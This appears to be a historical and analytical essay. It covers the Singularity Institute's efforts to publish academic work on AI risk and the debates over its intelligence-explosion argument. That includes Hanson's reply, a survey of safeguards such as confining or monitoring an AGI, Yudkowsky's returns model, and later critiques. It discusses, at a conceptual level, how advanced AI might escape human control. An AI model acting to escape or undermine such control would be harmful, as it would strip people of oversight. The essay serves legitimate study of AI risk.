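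The critic also thought that papers would bring the institute little prestige, because they impressed only a narrow part of society, and even there academics get most of their standing from elite universities. Muehlhauser replied that he cared about that narrow group, and about particular people in it rather than its average opinion. This was a reasonable reply to the first point, but the second depended on how those people would react, and neither he nor the critic had evidence about that.

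When the critic argued that it is hard to get people to read papers, Muehlhauser replied that it was easier than getting them to read the Sequences. The critic pointed out that the Sequences are much longer, and that a paper should be compared with a blog post of the same length. Muehlhauser explained that a paper had sometimes summed up what Yudkowsky had taken 30 posts to say, but he conceded that a summary need not be a paper and dropped the point.

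Muehlhauser said that plenty of journals would take the kind of paper the institute wrote, and that some already had. The critic accepted that an author can always find somewhere to publish, but thought that academic conventions limited what the author could say and forced awkward wording. Muehlhauser agreed about the limits and partly agreed about the wording. He replied that the institute put only certain things into papers and discussed the rest elsewhere. That protects the research, but it also means that academics who read only the papers see the most conventional part of the institute's thinking.

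The critic noted that the institute's supporters had not come from academia, and expected that whatever had attracted them would work again. Muehlhauser replied that several important people had come through papers. His own video supports the critic, at least on numbers. In it he credited *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in the institute's summer 2011 matching campaign and with bringing in several valuable people, which he admitted he had not expected. Fan fiction might still be the wrong way to reach philosophy professors.

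The institute's ideas had not come from academia either. Muehlhauser said people in every new field develop their ideas in conversation and correspondence long before they publish. The critic thought this only showed that papers were bad for those fields too. Muehlhauser was right, because where people think of an idea has little bearing on how they should later explain it to strangers.

He did not answer the tenth objection, that papers tend to break the "bottom line" rule. The phrase comes from an essay by Yudkowsky, which argues that someone who writes down a conclusion first and then collects arguments for it learns nothing about whether it is true. Academic papers usually state a thesis and then defend it, but so do many blog posts, and the author may have reached the thesis honestly before starting to write. The objection is stronger when an organisation pays someone to write a paper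 it wants, which the institute had just started doing.

The last complaint was that journals moderate strictly and badly. The critic knew a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over more than a year getting one paper published. Muehlhauser admitted that journals sometimes did this. *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, might reject a piece he and Bostrom had written because it was too philosophical and had no room to answer every common objection. The institute could give up on a journal like that, but it would then have to start again with new reviewers.

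An underlying question in many of these exchanges was what the journal stage adds. The critic said that if blog posts lacked references and structure, the institute could spend a little effort on better blog posts. Muehlhauser answered that the effort was not small, that Yudkowsky in particular found such writing very difficult, and that anyone who had done all that work might as well turn it into a paper. This is hard to reconcile with his view in December that most of the work came after the ideas were written up. The two views are consistent only if the institute was prepared to abandon a submission when the revisions required too much work, as he said it would.

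The critic also doubted that people who dismissed the institute for its lack of peer-reviewed papers would listen once it published some, and suspected they had other reasons for dismissing it. Muehlhauser disagreed, but had no evidence he could share. One commenter said Bostrom's papers had made him much more interested in the subject, partly because they were peer-reviewed but mostly because they were clear, rigorous and self-contained, which a good working paper can also be.

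### Other ways to spend the money

In May and June 2012, Muehlhauser described several alternatives in *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, a series for prospective donors. The table lists his figures and the prize the institute offered later that year.

| Route | Money | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with established academics | No estimate | No estimate |
| Grant to Rachael Briggs for a paper on TDT | $20,000 | Comments on drafts |
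| "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", a survey | $5,500 | 30 hours of Muehlhauser's time |
| "Open Problems in Friendly AI" | $40,000 | Two months of Yudkowsky's time and 250 hours of Muehlhauser's |
| Scholarly AI risk wiki | $414,000 | 1,920 hours, worth about $48,000 |
| AGI Impacts conference | No estimate | No estimate |
| Prize for the best paper on AGI safety | $1,000 | No estimate |

Writing with established academics probably helped the institute's publication record most. Three of its four journal articles in 2012 had a co-author with a university post. But when a reader asked in April 2011 whether such papers would still count as the institute's own publications, Muehlhauser said that Shulman had usually appeared only in the acknowledgements. Help of this kind can spread an idea but does little for the reputation of the people who thought of it. There were also few suitable partners.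 In *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (May 2012), Muehlhauser wrote that scholars as skilled and productive as Bostrom were extremely rare and that almost none cared about AI risk.

### The Briggs grant

The institute could also pay a scholar who did not already care about the subject. The grant to Briggs was for an introduction to timeless decision theory (TDT), which Newcomb's problem illustrates. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your choice can still cause. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so you should take both boxes, and you will probably get only $1,000. TDT treats your choice as the result of a calculation that the predictor has, in effect,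 already run, so you should take only the closed box, which will probably contain the $1 million.

Briggs was a good person to ask, since *The Philosopher's Annual*, which picks the ten best philosophy papers of each year, had chosen two of Briggs's earlier papers. The new paper had to appear in one of ten named journals, among them *Noûs*, *The Philosophical Review* and *Theory and Decision*, and the institute would comment on the outline and drafts. Muehlhauser suggested similar grants for other subjects. One might go to somebody like Steve Omohundro, who had argued in 2007 that advanced machines would come to behave like the rational agents of economic theory. Muehlhauser found that argument unpersuasive as it stood. Another grant might pay for work on how a machine could learn people's preferences from their inconsistent behaviour.

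Commenters thought the list of journals was a harsh condition. Even a good author can't guarantee acceptance, and review can take years, so someone whose payment depended on publication could wait a long time for it. Others replied that Briggs had accepted the terms, which were probably more lenient in detail. Some also thought the price was high, at $667 to $1,000 a page for a paper of 20 to 30 pages. But it was fairly ordinary. One commenter had recently written a paper for the US Department of Defense that cost $2,000 a page, of which he received only about a quarter. Requiring publication was more unusual. The American Educational Research Association offered up to $20,000 for a one-year project and asked only that the researcher write an article fit to submit.

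Someone else asked what would happen if Briggs worked on TDT for a few months and decided it was wrong. Muehlhauser said the situation was complicated, but he had also suggested paying for a paper objecting to CEV. Anyone who stated one of the institute's arguments clearly enough to attack it properly would have done at least half of the institute's work. This is a decent answer to the worry that the institute would be paying for conclusions, provided the contract allowed a hostile paper.

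The institute could also offer a prize, announcing a topic and a sum and letting anyone compete. This might attract good researchers it had never heard of, from several disciplines. But a very good researcher may not want to work for months without knowing whether they will be paid. A commenter proposed spending $10,000 on a grant and $10,000 on a prize and comparing the results.

The grant probably never produced the paper. The CV Briggs had online in March 2016 lists no article on TDT and no funding from the institute. It does list the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on expected utility theory and an Australian research grant for a project called "Decision Theory in Crisis", so Briggs had not lost interest in the field. If payment depended on publication, the institute may have lost little money.

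In April 2013 MIRI took the other route and announced a paper on TDT by Alex Altair, a former research fellow, that was shorter and more precise than Yudkowsky's draft. MIRI said it might submit the paper to a journal later but did not want readers to wait two years for it. This line of decision theory reached a leading philosophy journal only in 2020, eight years after the grant, when the *Journal of Philosophy*, which was not on the list of ten, published *Cheating Death in Damascus* by the philosopher Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defended functional decision theory, a successor to TDT.

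The "Responses" survey, a review of the problem and of proposed solutions, looks like much better value. Its forecast cash cost was $5,500, mostly for Sotala's time. Muehlhauser's 30 hours add $750 at $25 an hour, the rate implied by the wiki budget, for a total of $6,250, less than a third of the Briggs grant. The survey was also published, as a technical report in 2013 and in the journal *Physica Scripta* at the end of 2014, but those two more years of work and revision may well have raised the actual cost.

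Sotala also knew the material already and only needed to organise it, while Briggs would have had to master someone else's theory and compress it for sceptical specialists. But a survey by Sotala could not have had the same effect on those specialists as a paper by someone they already respected. The survey was the safer way for an organisation with a small budget to spend its money. The grant was a gamble on a single paper, though a reasonable one if Briggs could have changed what other philosophers read.

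### The wiki and the conference

Muehlhauser's largest proposal was an online encyclopedia of AI risk, modelled on Scholarpedia, where selected experts write the articles. It would have had about 110 articles at roughly the level of *Scientific American*. The institute would choose the authors, who would revise their articles in response to experts' comments, without formal peer review. He thought a linear paper was the wrong form for such a complicated argument. Even a 65-page article by the philosopher David Chalmers could not answer every objection that some reader would find obvious. On a wiki, a reader who doubted that AI would arrive soon could start with the timing, while one who already expected it could go straight to whether people could keep it confined.

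Most of the articles would have contained research that nobody had published, even in a blog post. Authors could turn one to three articles into a journal paper, or split an existing paper into several articles, so the work would only partly compete with journals.

The full price was about $462,000, or around $4,200 an article, which was more than a third of what the institute spent in 2012. Muehlhauser described the staff time as 80 hours a week for 24 months, but his total of 1,920 hours is right only for 80 hours a month. At 80 hours a week, the total would have been over 8,000 hours, and the staff time would have cost around $208,000 rather than $48,000.

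Several readers liked the idea, but others doubted that the wiki would last. One pointed out that the internet is full of abandoned wikis and that editors would have little reason to keep revising articles after the initial work. Muehlhauser agreed that volunteers would not be enough and planned to pay people. In his experience, well under a fifth of volunteers proved useful. Another commenter had noticed that Muehlhauser's own series of posts tended to cover the basics and stop before the interesting part, and did not want the institute to repeat this on a larger scale. This commenter preferred to write down the unpublished ideas as briefly as possible, improve LessWrong's existing wiki and hold an academic conference. Muehlhauser said that all three were under way, and in November 2012 a LessWrong post reported improvements to the old wiki. That was a sensible first step, since it cost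 far less and would still be useful if the larger project never happened.

"Open Problems in Friendly AI" was meant to set out the unsolved technical questions for researchers who might work on them. One was how a machine should make decisions when it can rewrite the part of itself that makes them. The paper would have cost about $60,000, or as much as three Briggs grants, counting two months of Yudkowsky's 2011 salary and Muehlhauser's hours at the wiki rate. Unlike an introduction to TDT, it would have given mathematicians who were already interested problems to work on.

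A new event called AGI Impacts met in Oxford in December 2012 alongside AGI-12, the fifth conference on artificial general intelligence. Muehlhauser hoped its sessions might grow into an annual conference on AI risk. One commenter worried that a separate conference or journal would cut the subject off from neighbouring fields, and another thought the institute had no academic credibility to lend to one. Holding the event at Oxford with AGI-12 partly addressed both concerns.

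Authors submitted an abstract of 400 to 800 words, and the organisers planned to publish a selection of the papers in a special volume of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. The call for papers, on the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* page, also announced the Singularity Institute's $1,000 "2012 Turing Prize for Best AGI Safety Paper", open to people attending either event. The institute wanted to reward technical progress as well as work that raised awareness. It gave the prize to Bill Hibbard, who was already one of its research associates, for *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*.

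The sessions brought in people from outside the institute's circle. SZTAKI, a Hungarian computer science institute, reports in *AGI Impacts conference (Oxford, 2012)* (2013) that its language technology group presented a paper on limiting the impact of AGI and that the special volume would include it. The volume came out in 2014, a year later than the organisers had planned.

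## The review papers on the intelligence explosion

When Muehlhauser became executive director in late 2011, the institute still had no short paper that explained its whole case to newcomers. He and Salamon had started one a few months earlier. In *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion* (2011), Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, said he wanted "something we could hand to people". The paper became "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", the first chapter after the editors' introduction in Springer's *Singularity Hypotheses*. Two longer works followed in 2013. Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed what people might do about the danger, and Yudkowsky tried to work out what would determine how fast machines could improve themselves.

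The chapter was hard to write because it drew on many subjects, from neuroscience to economics. Muehlhauser and Salamon often had to reduce a whole field to a sentence with two to eight citations, and a single paragraph could take several days. As a result, many steps in the chapter consist of a claim and a reference, and readers who doubt a claim have to look for the argument elsewhere.

The review papers were meant to rest on as few assumptions as possible. They did not rely on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or on machines being conscious. They also avoided detailed stories about the future, since every added detail makes a story less probable. They argued that an intelligence explosion could come about by many routes, as eyes and markets did, and that people tend to underestimate how likely such outcomes are. This argument works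 well for the arrival of human-level AI, which needs only one route to succeed. But the full case needs three claims to be true. Someone who gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the full case a 12.5% chance.

### Human-level AI before 2100

Muehlhauser and Salamon used "AI" only for systems that match or exceed people in virtually every field of interest. Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, did not qualify because it could not do original science. A system that qualified might be a program that people design from scratch, or a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as the original does.

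The review papers were pessimistic about forecasting. They argued that experts are overconfident and that a gut feeling about when AI will arrive is probably wrong. But they noted that people still have to decide whether to fund safety research, and any decision implies some sort of forecast.

One of their starting points was a toy model. Suppose that every year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, someone has tossed a coin that comes up "AI" with some fixed but unknown probability. If that probability were 10%, the chance of 56 years without AI would be only 0.9⁵⁶, or 0.3%. If it were 1%, the chance would be 57%. The long wait is therefore good evidence against AI arriving next year but weak evidence about the rest of the century. A forecast also depends on which probabilities you thought likely before the first toss. If you treat them all as equally likely,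 the chance of AI by 2100 is about 61%. If you favour very small probabilities, it can be far lower, and 56 tosses are too few to show which starting assumption is right.

They wrote that progress might slow if Moore's law ended, the easy discoveries ran out, a disaster interrupted science, or people chose not to build such machines. It might speed up with more hardware, better algorithms, larger datasets, advances in psychology and neuroscience, and tools that made science faster. Companies and governments would also have strong reasons to build the machines first. Emulation seemed more predictable than other approaches because it depends mostly on better scanning and bigger computers and doesn't require understanding intelligence.

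"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" argues that it would be a mistake to be 90% confident either that AI will arrive this century or that it won't. It calls the probability of AI this century significant, but acknowledges that this is a reasonable judgement, not a scientific finding.

The chapter's weak point is the step from its lists of factors to its conclusion. While the chapter was under review, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*. One reader, who had never read an article about AI before, found it a good introduction to the question but couldn't see how "significant probability" followed from the preceding text. It doesn't strictly follow, because the lists give the direction of each factor but not its size. This may not matter much for the chapter's purposes, since even a 10% chance would justify some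 research on safety.

### From human-level AI to far greater intelligence

For the second claim, they needed a definition of intelligence that did not depend on human abilities. They took one from Yudkowsky: an agent's power to steer the world towards what it prefers, across many kinds of problem, divided by the resources it uses. They saw no reason to think that people were near the upper limit, since we are only the first species to become clever enough to build a technological civilisation. They also listed seven advantages that a machine might have over a brain:

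- **Size.** A brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons and must fit inside a skull. A machine could fill a warehouse.
- **Speed.** Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second at most. Software can move to faster hardware.
- **Longer sequences.** Neurons fire slowly, so a brain can't quickly do anything that takes more than about 100 steps in a row.
- **Copying.** The first AI may take decades of research, but the next thousand only need more computers.
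- **Editing.** Programmers, or the AI itself, can change the code and test the result.
- **Shared goals.** Copies of one AI could all want the same thing and so cooperate better than people do.
- **Better reasoning.** A designer could leave out some of the biases that evolution gave us.

Commenters on the draft accepted most of these advantages but questioned how much they would add. One wrote that if every copy thinks alike, they may all dismiss the same promising idea, so a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics. Copies might also duplicate one another's work. Another commenter noticed that the first advantage, extra hardware, did not fit the definition, because hardware is a resource and adding it makes a machine more powerful but not more intelligent. A commenter suggested counting only the resources an agent uses to act on the world, such as money, and excluding those it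 uses to think. That would fix the definition, though it is hard to say whether a power supply should count.

To get from a machine with such advantages to an intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Salamon relied on Good's argument. They added that an AI would have a reason to improve itself because self-improvement helps with almost any goal. They also argued that if human researchers can create AI this century, a large population of more capable researchers should be able to go further and do it faster.

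This is the weakest step in the chapter's argument. The argument holds if the machines doing the research improve faster than the remaining problems get harder, and nothing in the list of advantages shows that they would. Muehlhauser and Salamon named the exhaustion of easy discoveries as something that could delay human-level AI, but gave it little attention once machines were doing the research. They mostly referred readers to Chalmers for the details of the process.

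### Control, and what they recommended

The third claim was that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. Machines far more intelligent than people would be better at science, manufacturing and strategy, and people would be in no position to negotiate with them. An AI might destroy what people value as a side effect unless someone had programmed it to preserve those things. An AI that shared human values could make discoveries in medicine and other fields much sooner than people would.

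Muehlhauser and Salamon thought advanced AI would be difficult to control for two reasons. First, many designs might have no clear place to specify a goal. Emulations copy the messy structure of a human brain, and programs evolved rather than written can be just as obscure. Second, even with a transparent design, nobody knew how to write down what people value, and Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted that teaching a machine by reward and punishment would be any easier.

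They supported that last point mainly by citing Yudkowsky, and much of the argument depends on it, because the danger would be much smaller if a machine could learn roughly what people want before it became powerful. The remark about negotiation is also too quick. Robin Hanson quotes a version of the passage in which people have nothing to offer that machines could not produce better. Economists have known since the early nineteenth century that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. A stronger argument would be that a machine might get what it wanted with less effort by taking it than by trading for it.

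Muehlhauser and Salamon mainly recommended changing the order of discoveries, so that safety research gets ahead of capability research and the first superhuman AI is a safe one. A commenter on the draft thought that market forces might do some of this, since few customers would buy unsafe machines. He also warned that a country or group that unilaterally gave up risky research would let somebody else take the lead. Muehlhauser and Salamon had little answer to that beyond asking for more work on the problem.

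### What readers changed

The authors posted the chapter in pieces starting in November 2011, calling the plan a Polymath Project for the subject. The pieces show some of the effects of criticism. The referees' reports are not public, so the visible changes are mostly ones that LessWrong readers asked for.

The largest change was a cut to the first version, *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, which opened with a section on scepticism. That section gave three examples of people who had reasoned well about the future with little data. Leo Szilard foresaw the nuclear chain reaction and kept his patent secret. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and came within 2°C. In his 1975 study of reactor safety, Norman Rasmussen anticipated details of the accident at Three Mile Island.

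Readers objected that nobody had yet observed a doubling of carbon dioxide, so Arrhenius had matched modern models rather than a measurement. One added that he had been lucky, because bad data had cancelled out the effects of his simplifications. Another said that anyone could pick out a few successes from a huge number of failed predictions. A third found the whole opening defensive and wanted to get to the interesting part. The section does not appear in the book, partly because, as Muehlhauser later explained, he and Salamon had not had time to check the examples. The cut probably made the chapter better, but it removed their only direct attempt to show that people can forecast this sort of thing at all.

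In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, Muehlhauser replaced that section with a plain account of what the chapter would and would not claim. One reader went through it almost line by line, objecting to phrases such as "the singularity is of great practical interest", which implies that the event is certain. The reader also pointed out that you can estimate a date by which steady progress should have produced emulation, but not the earliest date at which a breakthrough might.

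Comments on the later draft led to smaller changes. A reader found the paragraph on decisions under uncertainty confusing and offered a rewrite, which the published text resembles. Someone asked what it meant for experts to predict "better than chance" when a forecast is a spread of probabilities, and Muehlhauser and Salamon changed the wording. They also distinguished more carefully between intelligence and raw power. The draft had implied that humanity would get only one attempt at building AI safely. A commenter replied that people had already failed at it a million times without harm, and that what mattered was a failure nobody could recover from. In the book, Muehlhauser and Salamon made the more defensible claim that we may not get a second chance with the first superhuman AI.

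These changes made the chapter clearer and more accurate but did not change its structure. Another commenter had complained that the pages on self-improvement based a lot of speculation on little evidence, which better wording could not fix.

### Hanson's reply

The book printed a short comment by Hanson directly after the chapter. A LessWrong contributor who still remembered it later reposted it as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*. Hanson thought most of the chapter was beside the point. He argued that the worry was not specific to AI, so it hardly mattered when AI would arrive or how intelligent it would be.

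Hanson argued that human power over the world has grown faster after each great transition, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, and that values have changed faster when power grew faster. People therefore see more change within one lifetime than they used to, and the old increasingly share the world with younger people who are more powerful and want different things. He quoted the chapter's central warning with "descendants" in place of "machines". The warning still makes sense, and parents have had the same fear for a very long time.

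Parents respond by trying to pass on their values, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted much more than that, and Hanson called people who want this "value totalitarians". Such people would give up growth in capability to keep control of what later generations want, much as political totalitarians give up economic growth to keep control of society. Hanson doubted that it could work, because transparent AI would have to come early and be efficient. Then either every team would have to choose good values, or the first successful team would have to choose them and stop all the others. He was wary of the power this would require, but allowed that the idea deserved consideration.

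Hanson did not dispute the chapter's first two claims, that AI might arrive this century and that it might improve itself quickly. His reply to the third depends on whether AI systems are like descendants in the ways that matter. Children grow up with human brains among human beings, and they usually differ from their parents over things like religion or politics. Very few generations have had both the means and the wish to wipe out the one before. A machine built to pursue a badly specified goal might have no human values to start with. The contributor who reposted the comment observed that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child would not lead us to treat it like one.

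Hanson's comparison works much better for emulations. A copy of a person's brain would begin with that person's values and drift away from them, as descendants do. Hanson was right that the chapter covered emulations, although one commenter said it covered only AI loosely inspired by the brain. The sentence that mentioned such AI also named emulations. The chapter never explained why a copied person should worry us in the same way as a machine with an arbitrary goal.

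They also did not deal with Hanson's practical objection. To make sure that the first superhuman AI is safe, somebody has to get ahead of everyone else and then keep them from catching up, and people might reasonably fear whoever did. Hanson showed that the proposed solution had its own dangers, but he did not show that the problem was an ordinary one.

### Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey

"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" covered what to do about the risk, the subject Muehlhauser and Salamon had treated most briefly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the journal version in volume 90 of *Physica Scripta*. A physics journal was an unusual place for a survey about AI, and probably few machine ethicists would have come across it there by chance.

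Sotala and Yampolskiy began by summarising the argument for risk and then sorted the proposals by where the safeguard would be:

- **In society.** People might regulate research, give it up, enhance their own abilities so as to keep pace, or bring AGIs into existing legal and economic institutions. Doing nothing also belongs here, because some writers thought the danger too small or too distant to act on.
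- **Around the machine.** People might confine an AGI so that it has little contact with the world, or set up other systems to watch and restrain it.
- **Inside the machine.** Designers might build an AGI that is safe because of what it wants or how it works. Some proposals would lay down rules or values in advance, and others would have the machine learn or evolve them.

The survey usefully put the institute's work on safe design, its main concern, beside proposals from people who disagreed with it. A reader who knew only the institute's other papers might have thought that Friendly AI was the only alternative to disaster.

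Some ideas fit the scheme awkwardly. Ben Goertzel had suggested a "Nanny AI", a system somewhat more capable than people that would hold back more dangerous AI until humanity was ready. Sotala and Yampolskiy put it with the internal designs, because someone would have to build it safely, although its job would be to enforce a policy on everyone else. (Muehlhauser and Salamon suspected that building one would be about as hard as building a Friendly AI.)

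The scheme also mostly leaves out time. Legislators need years to regulate a technology, and confinement might hold a machine slightly cleverer than its guards but not one vastly cleverer. Proposals of all three kinds might help if an explosion took decades, but if it took a week, hardly anything would help except what the designers had already built into the machine. The usefulness of the survey's first two categories therefore depends largely on the speed of an explosion, which was the subject of Yudkowsky's report.

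### Yudkowsky on the returns to thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recommended the Muehlhauser and Salamon chapter as a compact overview and then addressed the weakest step in its argument. The institute, by then called MIRI, published the paper as its first technical report of the year rather than through a journal. MIRI also reprinted the paper in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of their long online argument.

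An AI can use its intelligence to improve itself, through faster computers, more computers or better algorithms, and then use its greater ability to make the next improvement. The central quantity is the return on this reinvested thinking, meaning how much each improvement contributes to the next. Whether the process leads to an intelligence explosion depends on that return.

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a pile of uranium, one neutron splits an atom and releases others, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. A simple example shows why it matters whether *k* is above or below 1. Suppose an AI gains 100 units of improvement, and every unit leads to *k* more in the next round:

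| *k* | Gains in the first rounds | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 50, 25 | The total never passes 200 |
| 1.1 | 100, 110, 121 | About 11,700 units a round after 50 rounds |
| 2 | 100, 200, 400 | 102,400 units a round after 10 rounds |

The time between rounds matters as much as *k*. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without those delayed neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died away. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. Fermi knew all this beforehand, so he could pull out the control rod a little at a time. Yudkowsky argued that nobody understood intelligence well enough to do the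 equivalent with AI. He added that he meant the pile only as a simple case to start from, not as an argument by analogy.

He then described three positions. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each further step in performance, so *w* units of work might yield only log(*w*) units of improvement. With base-10 logarithms, an AI that invests 1,000 units gains 3. If it adds those 3 and tries again, it gets log(1,003), or 3.0013, and further rounds change almost nothing. The sequence settles this quickly partly because each new gain replaces the last. If the AI kept every gain, it would never stop improving, but it would need more than 300 rounds to double its original 1,000 units, which is still not an explosion.

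In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and it is already full of clever people who reinvest what they discover. On this view, AI joins this growth gradually, and no single machine matters much compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed the view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed that the account was fair. Hanson still expected growth to become much faster, with the economy doubling every month to a year. At the fast end of that range, it would grow about 4,000-fold in twelve months.

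Yudkowsky defended the third position, an "intelligence explosion", in which *k* is well above 1 and the delays are short. As evidence, he argued that human evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more time to produce each further gain in mental ability. People have reinvested the rewards of farming, science and computers, but they have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do both, so its growth should be steeper than ours has been.

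The second half of this is the better argument because it gives a real reason to think that an AI could do more than human history suggests. The evidence from evolution is more doubtful, because natural selection did not use the brains it improved to design better ones. It shows that better brains were not very hard to find by trial and error, but not that a slightly better mind can find the next improvement more easily. Yudkowsky called his own summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified" and discussed the evidence at length later in the report.

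He proposed that people on each side write down their assumed curve of returns and say which historical facts would refute it, though he didn't claim to have measured *k* himself. The candidates included the growth of hominid brains, Moore's law and the steady improvement of chess programs. According to the LessWrong announcement, *New report*, he ended by posing the question as an open problem and explaining what it would take for MIRI to fund more work on it. This was more useful to academics than another overview, because an economist could work on the problem without first accepting that the world was in danger. But there is no agreed unit of intelligence, so two people can fit different curves to the same history.

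### Later judgements

The main dispute is still about returns. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in the leading journal *Philosophical Studies*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) granted for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He thereby accepted nearly all of Muehlhauser and Salamon's first claim, but he disputed their second. His article was a response to Chalmers and to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though most of it applies equally to the institute's papers.

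Thorstad gave five reasons for doubt. The claim is extraordinary and needs unusually good evidence, since it requires intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate through several powers of ten. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can limit a whole process, so if a tenth of the process can't be sped up, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Growth also runs into physical limits. Finally, intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

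He made particularly good use of Moore's law against Bostrom. The industry needed 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep computers doubling in capability at the same pace. Bostrom had suggested that the effort was roughly constant. On that assumption, progress gets easier as machines improve, and his model reaches infinite intelligence in 18 months.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) reached a more favourable view in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They split Yudkowsky's single quantity into three feedback loops, according to what the AI improves. The table gives the room for growth in powers of ten of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software.

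| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new system | About 50% | 13 powers of ten |
| Chip design and technology | Many months | About 65% | A further 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | A further 5, or 14 using all the sun's energy |

The software loop is the fastest and the most doubtful, and the authors expect it to start first. If it is too weak to produce an explosion, the other loops could still produce one later and less suddenly. The estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war, so the overall chances are lower.

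Their test for acceleration is close to Yudkowsky's *k*. Progress speeds up if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose AI does all the research and its speed rises in proportion to improvements in its software. At 1.2, each doubling then takes about 11% less time than the one before. At 3.6 it takes 39% less, and at 0.4 it takes nearly three times as long, so progress fizzles out. The range includes every position Yudkowsky described.

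The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Thorstad's figures for Moore's law imply that transistor numbers doubled about 21 times while research rose 18-fold, or just over 4 doublings. That is roughly 5 doublings of transistor numbers for each doubling of research, the same return that Davidson and colleagues report for computing power per dollar. Ideas became much harder to find, but returns stayed far above the level needed for acceleration. Returns would be lower if AI supplied only the thinking and not the laboratories and equipment, and past returns may not last. But diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, and Thorstad presented them as only one of several grounds for doubt.

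Thorstad's point about hardware and intelligence is harder to answer. Davidson and colleagues accept that each advance as large as the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 has taken about a thousand times more effective compute. On that basis, the 13 powers of ten available from software would allow about four more such advances. This could be an enormous change, but nobody can say whether it would leave machines as far above people as people are above mice, the sort of gap Thorstad thinks the hypothesis requires. Davidson and colleagues set no such threshold for what they call an intelligence explosion.

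Thorstad also considered what happens to the argument for danger without a rapid explosion. A machine that improved slowly would be less likely to get far ahead of its rivals, and people would have more time to react. Anyone who still expected a catastrophe would have to explain how less extraordinary abilities could cause one. The claim about goals could still hold, but the case for urgency would need more support than Muehlhauser and Salamon gave it.

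Even people who take a rapid explosion seriously now worry about more than losing control of AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and lists dangers including new weapons of mass destruction and governments that use AI to hold on to power. An AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could make both of these dangers worse. Hanson had raised a similar fear of concentrated power in his reply to the chapter.

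## The Singularity Hypotheses volume and its critics

Muehlhauser and Salamon's overview appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, which also included chapters by people who thought belief in the singularity was a kind of religion. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, edited the book with three philosophers, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. They printed short commentaries after most of the chapters. The book gave the institute several written responses from named academics, which it had rarely received before.

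### What the editors wanted

In their call for essays, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, Eden, Søraker and Moor complained that much of what people heard about the singularity came from fiction, artists and "apocalyptic propaganda". They wanted to know whether the idea could become a scientific claim that evidence might refute. They set contributors 15 questions, including what exactly is accelerating, what conditions an intelligence explosion would need, and whether Moore's law is on a par with the laws of thermodynamics. Eden, Moor and colleagues reprinted the questions in *Singularity Hypotheses*.

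Their overview chapter covers two quite different ideas. In one, machines improve themselves until they far exceed people, and in the other, people use technology to become more than human. The editors required a singularity hypothesis of either kind to combine acceleration with a sharp break in history. This definition fits the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* extended trend curves in computing and put the break at about 2045. It fits the institute less well, because Muehlhauser and Salamon had avoided relying on such curves, and Good's argument could still hold if progress were slow until machines began doing AI research. Under this definition, a critic who had answered Kurzweil could easily seem to have answered the institute too.

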